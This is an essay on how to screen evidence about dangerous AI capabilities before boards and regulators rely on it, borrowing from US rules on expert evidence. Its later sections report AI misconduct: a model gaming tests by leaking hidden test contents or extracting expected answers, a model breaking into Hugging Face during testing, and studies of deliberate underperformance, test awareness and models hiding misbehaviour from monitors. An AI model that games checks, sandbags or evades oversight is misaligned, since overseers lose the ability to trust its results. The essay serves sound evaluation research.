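# Screening AI safety evidence before decision-makers rely on it

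## How safety evidence reaches the people who decide

Companies that build the most capable AI models test each new one for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Executives use the results to decide whether to keep training the model, use it internally or offer it to customers, and regulators increasingly receive documents that draw on the same tests. Before anyone weighs this evidence, a threshold review, or gatekeeping, checks whether it is sound enough for a decision-maker to rely on at all. The reviewer asks, for instance, whether the test was valid or whether the developer tested the right model.

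Following one claim from the test to the decision helps show where such a check could take place. Suppose a developer wants to state that a new model cannot give serious help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. This is an inability claim, meaning that the model counts as safe because it lacks an ability, so nobody has to show that a filter or monitor would prevent misuse.

### From a worry to a score

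"Serious help" can't be measured until somebody defines it. Developers do this in a safety framework, a company-wide policy for managing severe risks from their models. METR, an organisation that itself tests AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The elements they share include conditions for halting development, a timetable for tests, an intention not to underestimate the model when testing it, and some form of internal and external oversight.

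A framework centres on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer's own rules require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two, High and Critical, for each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice enough help to create a known threat, compared with what that person could have done with the tools of 2021. It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could engineer a threat from start to finish without human intervention once connected to the right equipment. These definitions let the developer make the specific claim that a model is below High.

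A company runs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, because it can't safely let novices try to make a pathogen with the model's help. OpenAI uses two kinds. Its "scalable" evaluations are automatic and measure proxies, which are tasks that stand in for the real danger. Each has an indicative threshold, a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. "Deep dives" are slower and include attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. The biology evaluations cover five stages of making a weapon, from idea to release, and include questions on topics such as how to troubleshoot a laboratory process.

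The score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what the model can do. OpenAI undertakes to test at the most capable settings, on a version of the model that almost never refuses, and with the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and lets it work in steps). Even then, the company sensibly regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world, which means the model may be capable of more. Our claim that the model is unable to do something needs an upper bound, and no test result supplies one alone. Somebody also has to argue that more effort, better tools or another year of work would not have changed the result.

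### Putting the argument on paper

Developers write up such arguments in several kinds of document. A system card is a public document that accompanies a model and summarizes its tests and safeguards. A risk report is a developer's assessment of the risks its models pose and the measures against them. The most demanding is the safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for years.

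A safety case starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe. It has four parts, and the sketch that Buhl and colleagues give for an imaginary model makes them concrete:

- The scope describes the model and its users, here anyone with a free online account. It also states the assumptions, among them a margin for a year of better prompting and scaffolding. Once the model has outgrown the margin, the developer must write a new case.
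- The objective is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths.
- The argument is one of inability: experts have drawn red lines for dangerous capabilities, and the model crosses none of them.
- The evidence includes the evaluation report with the script that produced it, a report by outside testers, the experts' reasons for the red lines, and a forecast of what later improvements could add.

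The sketch is an illustration, not a claim that a case built this way would be sound. It does show how far the evidence is from the objective, since no set of laboratory questions yields a probability of one in ten million. The argument has to connect the two, and much of it depends on the red lines themselves. Buhl and colleagues therefore insist that a developer must both show that it followed its own framework and explain why a model below the thresholds is safe enough.

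They describe three stages: the developer writes the safety case, a reviewer checks it, and it goes to the decision-maker, the person or body that acts on the evidence. In their summary, the typical reviewer is an independent third party such as an auditor, and the typical decision-maker is a board of directors or a regulator. The body of the paper also allows other arrangements. The reviewer may be internal, and sometimes one body, such as a regulator, both reviews and decides. For a company that uses safety cases only for its own purposes, they outline a process in which one team writes the case, a second team reviews and approves it, and leaders decide.

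The main argument for safety cases is that explicit reasoning is easier to attack. A reviewer can find the weak step, and when a piece of evidence changes, everyone can see which conclusions depended on it. Critics in older industries reply that safety cases create false confidence, because adequate ones are hard to write and review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. They also say that developers and regulators still had to build, among other things, the capacity to review them.

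### What hangs on the claim

A claim about a model's abilities can affect four decisions: whether to continue training, whether to let employees use the model, whether to release it, and how strong the safeguards should be at each point. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides this process into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

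Training is the newest of these decision points. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the phase in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. It treated full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". By November, OpenAI was listing safety cases among the processes it had already introduced.

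A mistaken belief about a model's abilities can have consequences long before release. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been running its new monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing bill, so developers have an ongoing reason to reserve it for models they believe are dangerous, and they base that belief on evidence of the kind described here.

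### Who writes and who decides

OpenAI has published the most detailed description of this route. Under its 2025 framework, staff compile the results of automatic evaluations into a Capabilities Report and submit it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of leaders from different parts of the company. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deep dive. If the model has crossed a threshold, a Safeguards Report must describe the ways severe harm could occur, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group then makes a recommendation, OpenAI Leadership approves or rejects it, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

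OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the work was under way because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates back to 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by December, and it has kept using the old thresholds. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the company's Astra model as Critical in cybersecurity, the first model to get that label. On 5 November, OpenAI gave the same rating to a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. In 2025 OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but as far as the public record shows, it did not do so.

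OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applies parts of the same approach to legal requirements in California and the European Union. It does not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation when it announced the new document. In the November post, OpenAI writes that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review its determinations at each stage, which leaves open how many of them the group sees.

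Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, organises its process around risk reports, which the company writes itself. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, has separate sections on the contents of these reports, the procedure for them, redactions and external review. Under the second version of the policy, from 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final determination. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by a research institute for AI governance, picks out two special cases in the February 2026 version:

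- The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the company's management that elects board members, must approve the report if the decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk that Anthropic adds to what other developers already create.
- An independent third party reviews the report if the model is "highly capable", which GovAI calls a very high bar, and Anthropic also judges that it has redacted the report significantly.

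Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months, so any account of who approves what can go out of date quickly.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls the thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework "critical capability levels". Under the September 2025 version, the company reviews a safety case before it launches a model that has reached one of these levels, and a corporate governance body judges whether the case is adequate. Google may have changed this arrangement since.

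In each of these procedures, the developer both writes the evidence and makes the decision. Outsiders take part when the company asks them to or when particular conditions hold. A later section discusses how much power and independence the in-house reviewers have.

### One sentence for the board

By the time our claim gets to a board meeting, it may read: "The model does not reach the High threshold for biology." That sentence can summarize weeks of testing, and some information has been lost at every step.

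A score alone doesn't show how the test was run. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says an assessment increasingly needs to disclose the system tested, its tools and test software, the elicitation methods, the resources available, and the checks testers used to validate the results. Without those details, a score of 40% could come from a strong model tested with little elicitation effort or a weak one tested with a lot.

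Interpretation then turns the score into a yes or a no, so a model just under the indicative threshold gets the same verdict as one far below it. The verdict can also apply to other models. Under OpenAI's framework, if the company fine-tunes, compresses or distils a model that is below High, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to believe its abilities have grown significantly. The evidence the board reads about a model may therefore come from tests of a different one.

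Information is next lost when the report is written. OpenAI's Capabilities Report contains the results and any "noteworthy observations" that should affect how people read them, and whoever writes it has to decide what is noteworthy. If a tool crashed in a third of the runs, or the model wrote in several transcripts that it seemed to be in a test, reviewers learn of this only if the writer thought it mattered or if they ask for the transcripts.

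Even when a doubt about a test gets into the report, it has no fixed place in the review. OpenAI's reviewers judge the totality of the evidence, including whether the method was sound. A reviewer who suspects that a test did not work can therefore weigh that suspicion against the test's reassuring result, although the result should carry no weight if the suspicion is right. Leadership then receives a recommendation, and the public gets an account that OpenAI may redact or summarise.

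Directors cannot read thousands of transcripts, so most of them will only ever understand the evidence through a good summary. But a summary can accurately describe a flawed test, and a director who reads only the summary cannot tell that the test was flawed. This raises the question of who checks the evidence behind the summary, and when.

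## What it means to screen evidence before it is weighed

American courts face the same question whenever an expert testifies. Jurors can't check a toxicologist's lab work, just as directors can't read thousands of transcripts, so a judge first decides whether the work is sound enough for the jury to hear about. Lawyers call this admissibility. If the judge admits the work, the jury decides how much to believe it, which lawyers call weight.

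A threshold review makes the same division for AI safety evidence, with a reviewer checking the foundations before anyone weighs the result. (The name has nothing to do with capability thresholds.) A foundation is anything that must hold for a result to bear on the claim at all. For example, the test must measure the ability in question, the scorer must work, and the developer must have tested the model its claim is about. Weight is how much the evidence should affect the decision once the reviewer has accepted it.

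A result supports a claim if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, measures how strong the support is. Suppose a working biology test gives a low score to 95% of harmless models and 5% of dangerous ones. A low score is then 19 times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. Now suppose a bug in the scoring software marks every answer wrong. Harmless and dangerous models all score low, so the ratio is 1 and a low score is no evidence either way.

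A reviewer often won't know which of these situations applies. If there is a 50% chance that the software has the bug, the ratio falls from 19 to about 1.9, and even a 10% chance lowers it to 6.6. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest doubt about something a strong result depends on can remove most of the result's weight as evidence.

A careful decision-maker could do this calculation for every piece of evidence without rejecting any. A threshold review instead sets a minimum standard that evidence must meet. If the evidence falls short, the reviewer either withholds it (exclusion), as courts normally do, or passes it on with its defect stated (flagging).

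### Three cases about experts

For seventy years, the leading American test for admitting scientific evidence came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), which required a technique to be generally accepted in its field. A judge had to find out whether scientists in the field accepted the technique, but did not have to examine the science.

The Supreme Court replaced that test for federal courts in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). Two boys had serious birth defects, and their families blamed Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy. The manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies of over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that the drug caused malformations. The families' eight experts relied on animal and test-tube studies, on the drug's chemical similarity to other substances, and on unpublished reanalyses of the human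 data. The lower courts excluded this testimony because it lacked general acceptance. The Supreme Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's reasoning is scientifically valid and whether it applies to the facts in dispute.

*Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) lists five factors that the Court offered: whether anyone can test the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, whether standards govern its use, and how widely the relevant scientists accept it. These factors are aids to judgement, not a checklist, so a method can pass despite being new or fail despite being popular.

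Two other parts of the opinion matter for AI evidence. The first is the requirement that evidence "fit" the question being decided. The Court's example was a study of the phases of the moon, which could help a jury decide whether a certain night was dark but not whether somebody behaved irrationally that night. The second is that judges should evaluate an expert's methods, not the conclusions.

That second instruction turned out to be too simple. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer claimed that PCBs, chemicals in the fluid of the transformers he worked on, had promoted his disease. His experts cited studies in which infant mice developed a different type of tumour after injections of massive doses. They also cited four studies of exposed people. One did not conclude that PCBs were responsible, another found no statistically significant increase in lung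 cancer deaths, a third did not mention PCBs, and the people in the fourth had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the experts' opinions. It said that methods and conclusions are not entirely distinct, and that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion. An opinion could therefore be excluded even if every study it cited was sound.

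*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen scientific testimony to all expert testimony, including testimony based on skill and experience, and let judges choose whichever Daubert factors suit the field. A tyre had blown out on a minivan, killing a passenger. The family's expert examined the tyre by sight and touch and concluded that it was defective. His rule was to blame the manufacturer unless he found at least two of four signs of misuse. The Court accepted that an experienced person can learn a lot from inspecting a tyre, but asked whether this expert's approach could show why this tyre had failed, when the tread was bald in places and punctures had been badly repaired. This is probably the most useful of the three cases for a reviewer of AI evidence, because much AI safety testing, such as an expert's attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, is closer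 to the tyre inspector's craft than to a clinical trial.

### Who has to prove what

Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains the test. Under the wording in force since December 2023, the party that offers an expert must show the court that four things are more likely than not:

- The expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury (or a judge sitting without one) to understand the evidence or settle a disputed fact.
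- The testimony rests on sufficient facts or data.
- It is the product of reliable principles and methods.
- The expert's opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

The standard predated 2023, since the Supreme Court had settled on "more likely than not", or a preponderance of the evidence, in 1987. Furman (2026), writing as chair of the committee that drafts these rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts and litigants had nonetheless been treating the requirements for admission as questions of weight. A judge who doubted that an expert had enough data would still let the jury hear the opinion and consider that doubt themselves. OpenAI's reviewers can do much the same when they judge the totality of the evidence.

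The burden of proof matters most when the record is incomplete. If nobody can tell whether a method worked, the party offering the evidence has not shown that it did, and the evidence is excluded. An equivalent rule for AI would require the developer to show that its scorer worked, rather than require the reviewer to prove that it failed.

Under Rule 702, a judge may not exclude an expert for being wrong, or pick the better of two experts who both used reliable methods. The official note to the 2000 version of the rule says that a party must show only that its expert's conclusion is reliable, not that it is correct, so two experts who contradict each other can both testify. Daubert left "shaky but admissible" evidence to cross-examination, opposing evidence and the judge's instructions to the jury. Likewise, a reviewer of AI evidence who suspects that a model is dangerous would have to let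 through a sound test suggesting that it is safe.

American law requires less proof of some other facts. Furman's example is a statement that a lawyer offers to show someone's state of mind, which is relevant only if that person heard it. The lawyer needs only enough evidence for a jury to reasonably find that the person did. The same lower standard applies to authenticity, or whether an item is what the party says it is. Furman reports that some courts have used the lower standard where they should have used the higher one. In May 2026 the committee proposed to write the preponderance standard into the general rule on admissibility (Rule 104) and to simplify the test for relevance. I don't expect this distinction to be worth copying for AI. The question "Is this the model you tested?" resembles one of authenticity, but a developer can answer it from its own records and doesn't need a lower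 standard.

### Evidence that software produces

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, so a party could avoid its requirements by giving the jury a program's output directly, or through a technician who ran the program but knows nothing about how it works. The committee drafted Rule 707 to apply the requirements of Rule 702 to such output.

The proposal is not law and may never become law. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish a draft, with the Justice Department dissenting. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) reports that the committee had held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments by the following spring. The Justice Department argued that existing rules already cover the relevant evidence and, in a letter described in Law360's *Key Details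 To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, predicted "profound and non-salutary impacts on litigation". Other critics feared that the rule would cover routine material such as location data and surveillance footage, or that only rich litigants could afford the experts it called for. Supporters told the committee that courts were already admitting AI output without expert testimony, especially in criminal cases.

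On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance the rule. It revised the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence and to require advance notice to the other side. The new text would also ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a court could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The committee would have to republish the rule for comment before advancing it, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. At a meeting in Boston on 15 October, invited experts struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, as Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) recounts. By 3 November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, according to Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking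 Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026).

Rule 707 concerns what AI produces for a trial, not tests of whether an AI model is dangerous, but the questions in the draft note accompanying the revised text would suit either purpose. Judges are to consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, what records it keeps, whether others can reproduce or audit the output, and whether evaluators independent of the developer have examined it. Vendors could find these questions hard to answer. Singh and Devi point out that courts often know little about the private datasets on which companies test their systems, and that trade secrecy can restrict peer review. If nobody can explain a system, the note allows a party to show instead, through an expert, how it was trained and to prove, for example with validation studies, that it has a low error rate.

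### A method that works and a method used properly

"Reliable" covers two different things in Rule 702. In *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called them foundational validity and validity as applied. A method has foundational validity if studies have shown it to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, at measured levels that suit its intended use. It has validity as applied if the person using it was able to apply it reliably and did so in the case at hand. The council matched these to the rule's third and fourth requirements.

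Fingerprints show why both are necessary. An examiner compares a smudged, partial print from a crime scene with a suspect's print and judges by eye whether they match. The council found only two properly designed studies of examiners' accuracy. It concluded that the method is foundationally valid, but that false matches are more common than most jurors probably assume. The rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on an FBI study, and 1 in 18 based on a study by a Florida police laboratory.

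None of this establishes that a particular match is right. To judge that, the council wanted to know whether the examiner had taken proficiency tests, had written down the features of the crime-scene print before looking at the suspect's, and had heard other facts about the case that might have influenced the comparison. It also wanted to know whether the print was as clear as those in the studies. An examiner who fell short on these points might have misused a method that works. But the council held that neither experience nor good professional practice can make up for missing studies. The Justice Department declined to adopt the council's recommendations on admissibility, so the distinction is influential scientific advice but does not bind courts.

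The same two questions apply to our biology test. Someone has to show that low scores on the test indicate an inability to help a novice, and that this particular run was carried out properly. Developers can describe a run in great detail, down to the number of attempts per test item, without showing that low scores indicate this inability.

### Jobs that look similar

A threshold review is easy to confuse with four other jobs. One is weighing the evidence. If an outside laboratory reported a more worrying result than the low biology score, a threshold reviewer would examine each result separately and ask whether the test behind it could have revealed the danger if it existed. Someone weighing the evidence would ask which result should count for more.

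Running fresh tests produces new evidence, which will also need checking. A threshold reviewer may rerun a handful of questions to check that the scorer works, but only to decide whether the old result can still be used. An audit of a company checks whether staff followed the written procedure, kept records and reported to the right people. A company can follow its procedure and still use a test that measures the wrong thing.

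Approving a release is a decision about the model, and it depends on safeguards, benefits and the law as well as test results. Evidence can pass a threshold review and still show that the model is too dangerous to release. If evidence fails the review, the decision-maker has one less reason to think the model safe, even though the reviewer has not found it dangerous. Losing that reason matters a great deal in a safety case, which starts by presuming that the system is unsafe.

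The AI industry has no exact term for this check. The closest is "confirmatory assessment", from *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The report sorts outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine how the developer ran its own tests and whether the evidence supports its conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they test the model or its safeguards with their own methods. In supplementation, they provide the developer with expertise or extra staff.

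Confirmation can be a methodology review, replication or a holistic review, which correspond fairly well to the legal ideas. A methodology review checks foundational validity, meaning whether a test measures what its designers claim. Replication helps check validity as applied by rerunning selected tests, usually those whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. A holistic review examines the reasoning from the results to the safety conclusion, so it is suited to catching an analytical gap like the one in Joiner.

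Doing only one of these reviews leaves part of the evidence unchecked because, as the Forum acknowledges, each has limits. A methodology review can't catch errors that appear only when the test runs. Replication can, but it is often difficult to arrange because it needs a nearly identical model and full documentation of the original procedure, including the exact prompts. A holistic review relies on documents that describe how a system is supposed to operate, which may not be how it actually operates.

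Confirmatory assessment also lacks the minimum standard and the set consequence for failing it that make the courts' procedure a screen. The Forum describes what its members do or are considering, in language full of "may" and "where appropriate", but doesn't say what evidence must meet. When evidence does badly, the reviewers make recommendations, and the developer can take the result to its executives regardless. The Forum does improve on the courts in timing. It notes that methodology reviews are most valuable early, while the developer can still change the test, whereas a judge usually sees an expert's work after it is finished.

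### Three hard cases

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot break into real computer networks, and supports the claim with low scores on capture-the-flag exercises, in which players hunt for a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. The exercises are well made and the scoring is accurate. The Forum gives this kind of test as an example of one that may measure skill at puzzles rather than skill at attacking real targets. If skill at one does not predict skill at the other, a dangerous model could score as low as a harmless one. The evidence then fails at the threshold because it does not fit the claim. It would pass if the developer claimed only that the model is bad at these exercises.

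The developer can still support the stronger claim by showing that any real attack requires a skill the exercises test. A model that lacks a necessary skill lacks the whole ability, which is why the Forum suggests checking whether biology tests measure the abilities that experts have identified as necessary for making a weapon. If the developer can show only that people who are good at the exercises tend to be good at real attacks, the scores pass the screen but carry less weight. If it can show no connection, the reviewer should exclude the scores.

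In the second case, the test is broken but its conclusion happens to be true. The model cannot help a novice make a pathogen. During the test, the tool it needed for searching the scientific literature crashed on every question, and the model scored zero. This evidence fails screening because a dangerous model would also have scored zero. It still fails if later research proves the conclusion right, and the decision-maker should rely on that research instead. A reviewer who accepted the broken test because later research agreed with it would have no grounds for rejecting the same test when the next model scored zero.

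Not every flaw has this effect. If the scorer gave marks for wrong answers and the model still did badly, a stricter scorer could only have lowered the score, so the test is still good evidence of inability. A reviewer therefore has to work out which way the flaw biases the result before excluding it. When nobody can tell, the burden of proof is on the developer, and the reviewer excludes the result until the developer can show that the flaw did no harm.

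In the last case, a model scores below the indicative threshold on a sound test of laboratory troubleshooting, and the summary for the board says that the model "cannot help anyone make a biological weapon". The score passes the screen, but that sentence fails and should be rewritten because it claims far more than the test measured. Excluding the score as well would deprive the board of good evidence. Courts make a similar distinction. The note to the 2023 amendment warns forensic experts against claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective and could be wrong, even where they may testify about the comparison itself.

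A summary can also mislead without saying anything false, for example by giving the correct score but omitting that the test had only a dozen questions. A court would normally still admit the summary and consider the omission when weighing it, since the opposing lawyer can bring out the missing fact in cross-examination. Boardrooms seldom have anyone with that job, so a board's reviewer has reason to be stricter than a judge and send back a summary whose omissions would change how a director reads the result.

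## What the foundations of a capability or safety claim are

In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI wrote that during cybersecurity tests they were unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. A reader can treat a result like this as a sign that a model lacks the ability only if seven things hold:

- The test measures the ability that the claim names.
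- The testers tried hard enough to bring that ability out.
- The scorer gave the right marks.
- The model had not already seen the answers.
- The model did not change its behaviour because it recognised the test.
- The testers ran enough trials.
- The system they tested is the one the company will release.

### The ability that the test measures

Tests of dangerous abilities rely on proxies. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the example of a multiple-choice test on how to synthesise a pathogen. Jo and Wilson point out in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) that anyone who treats a score as evidence of an ability has already assumed what the ability is and how it shows up in a test.

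As with the capture-the-flag exercises, an inability claim rests on the assumption that the harm requires the skill the proxy tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explain that this assumption fails if there is another route to the harm. For example, a model that is bad at writing attack code might still get into a network by tricking an employee into giving up a password. They think developers could justify the assumption for misuse by people, provided the testers understand an attacker's options as well as the attacker does. But they see no clear way to justify it for a model acting on its own, which might find a route that no human would use.

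Failing an easy test is therefore more reassuring than failing a hard one, because a model that can't do basic tasks probably can't do harder ones. The essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* describes how models pass the easy tests as they improve, which doesn't prove that they are dangerous, and companies move on to harder tests. A model that fails only the hardest test has already shown most of the skills involved, so the developer has much less room for error.

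OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model released in April 2026, reports that the model had "saturated" the professional-level capture-the-flag exercises, meaning that they could no longer distinguish it from a better model. To argue that GPT-5.5 was below the Critical threshold, OpenAI relied on a much more realistic test, in which the model spent days looking for flaws in widely used, hardened software such as browsers. It found credible leads and in some cases gained partial control, but never produced a complete working attack. This test is a very close proxy for the ability in question. But because each run takes days, a developer can't easily repeat it hundreds of times, so the added realism means fewer trials.

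The same card shows how a developer can connect a narrow skill to a larger danger. In one biology test, GPT-5.5 had to find the one true binder among five candidate proteins. OpenAI set its level of concern at 50% correct because experiments are expensive and errors compound from step to step, so one unreliable step can hold back a whole project. A reviewer can examine this argument, most obviously by asking whether an attacker would need that step at all.

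Well-known measures have problems of this kind too. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model completes successfully half the time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Anyone who assumed in a safety argument that every tenfold increase was equally hard would misjudge how close a model was to a threshold.

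### How hard the testers tried

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives two examples of how much elicitation matters. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, raised the budget for its simulated network attacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the limit. GPT-5.5 also did better on OpenAI's network exercises when the scaffold condensed earlier work so that the model kept track of what was relevant.

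A score that is still rising when the budget runs out doesn't show the most a model can do. OpenAI recommends describing it as performance under a particular scaffold and budget, and regards avoidable under-elicitation as a measurement failure. A reviewer can therefore ask for the scores at several budgets. If the last few increases didn't raise the score, the developer has a reasonable case that more effort of the same kind wouldn't either, though a new tool or further training still might.

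Refusals can cause the same error, since a model that won't answer scores no better than one that can't. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological risks, found that GPT-5.5's high refusal rate limited what it could conclude from one of its practical tests. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers more access than attackers would have, including permission to fine-tune the model and versions of it without safety training. They think this may be enough for assessing misuse. To assess harm that a model might cause by itself, testers would have to get close to the limit of its abilities, and nobody has shown how to tell when they have.

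A test result is only a lower bound on what a system can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) also stresses, so *Safety Cases* (2024) says developers should leave a large margin of safety. Its example is GPT-2, an early, weak language model that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, although even then it was hard to rule out that later scaffolding would make it dangerous. The paper predicts that inability arguments will become less useful over time, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive tasks would probably have some of the dangerous abilities too.

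### Whether the marks are right

OpenAI's playbook describes "broken problems", such as wrong answer keys, missing files and unreliable services, as common enough to be a standard risk. These faults lower a model's score, while reward hacking, in which a model gets credit through a shortcut, raises it. METR first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after people reviewed the successes and removed those that came from reward hacking.

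The problem was much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) tested the model in June, before its release, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted intermediate work with hidden code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

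METR could score these attempts in three ways:

| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

These figures differ by a factor of more than 20, yet they describe the same runs of the same model. Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, when it may have found cheating easier. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding them left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

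METR said that none of the three was a robust measurement. In the terms of a threshold review, it flagged its own headline result instead of picking the most convenient version. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The conclusion may well be right, but a reviewer would have to check the foundations of those other benchmarks before relying on it.

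Besides cheating, a shortage of hard tasks can also produce such wide ranges, because testers can't say where a model's ability ends without enough tasks that it fails. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November, under a title that also described these abilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new tasks included designing an AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. Automatic scoring would help little with such a task,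 so a person scores it, and their judgement also needs checking.

### Whether the model knew the answers, or the test

If test questions or their answers appeared in the training data, or if the model can find them online during the test, its score may reflect memory or search instead of skill. This usually doesn't weaken a claim that the model lacks a capability, because a model that has seen the answers and still fails is, if anything, less capable than its score suggests.

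Other claims are more vulnerable to test questions appearing in the training data. If a developer says that a new model is no more capable than the last one, but only the old model was trained on the questions, the old model's inflated score would hide a real increase. If a developer says that a model refuses harmful requests, but trained it on the same public list of requests used in the test, the model may have learned to refuse only those particular sentences. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or new tasks, and to test whether a model can reproduce details of a task before it has solved it.

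Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It might lead the model to do worse on a test of dangerous abilities or behave better on a test of its conduct. It can also distort several tests at once, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it seems.

OpenAI's playbook describes how Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform. Apollo gave the model reason to think that a high score could lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still got 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on another task. Apollo also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of these samples, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test, compared with 0% in a comparison condition. The high scores are therefore some evidence that GPT-5.5 doesn't hide its abilities,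 but weaker evidence about what it would do when it suspected nothing. Nobody could have known about this weakness from the scores alone.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behaviour. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A clean record could therefore come from a well-behaved model or from one that hides its misbehaviour, and a reviewer would need other evidence to tell which.

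### What "it never succeeded" proves

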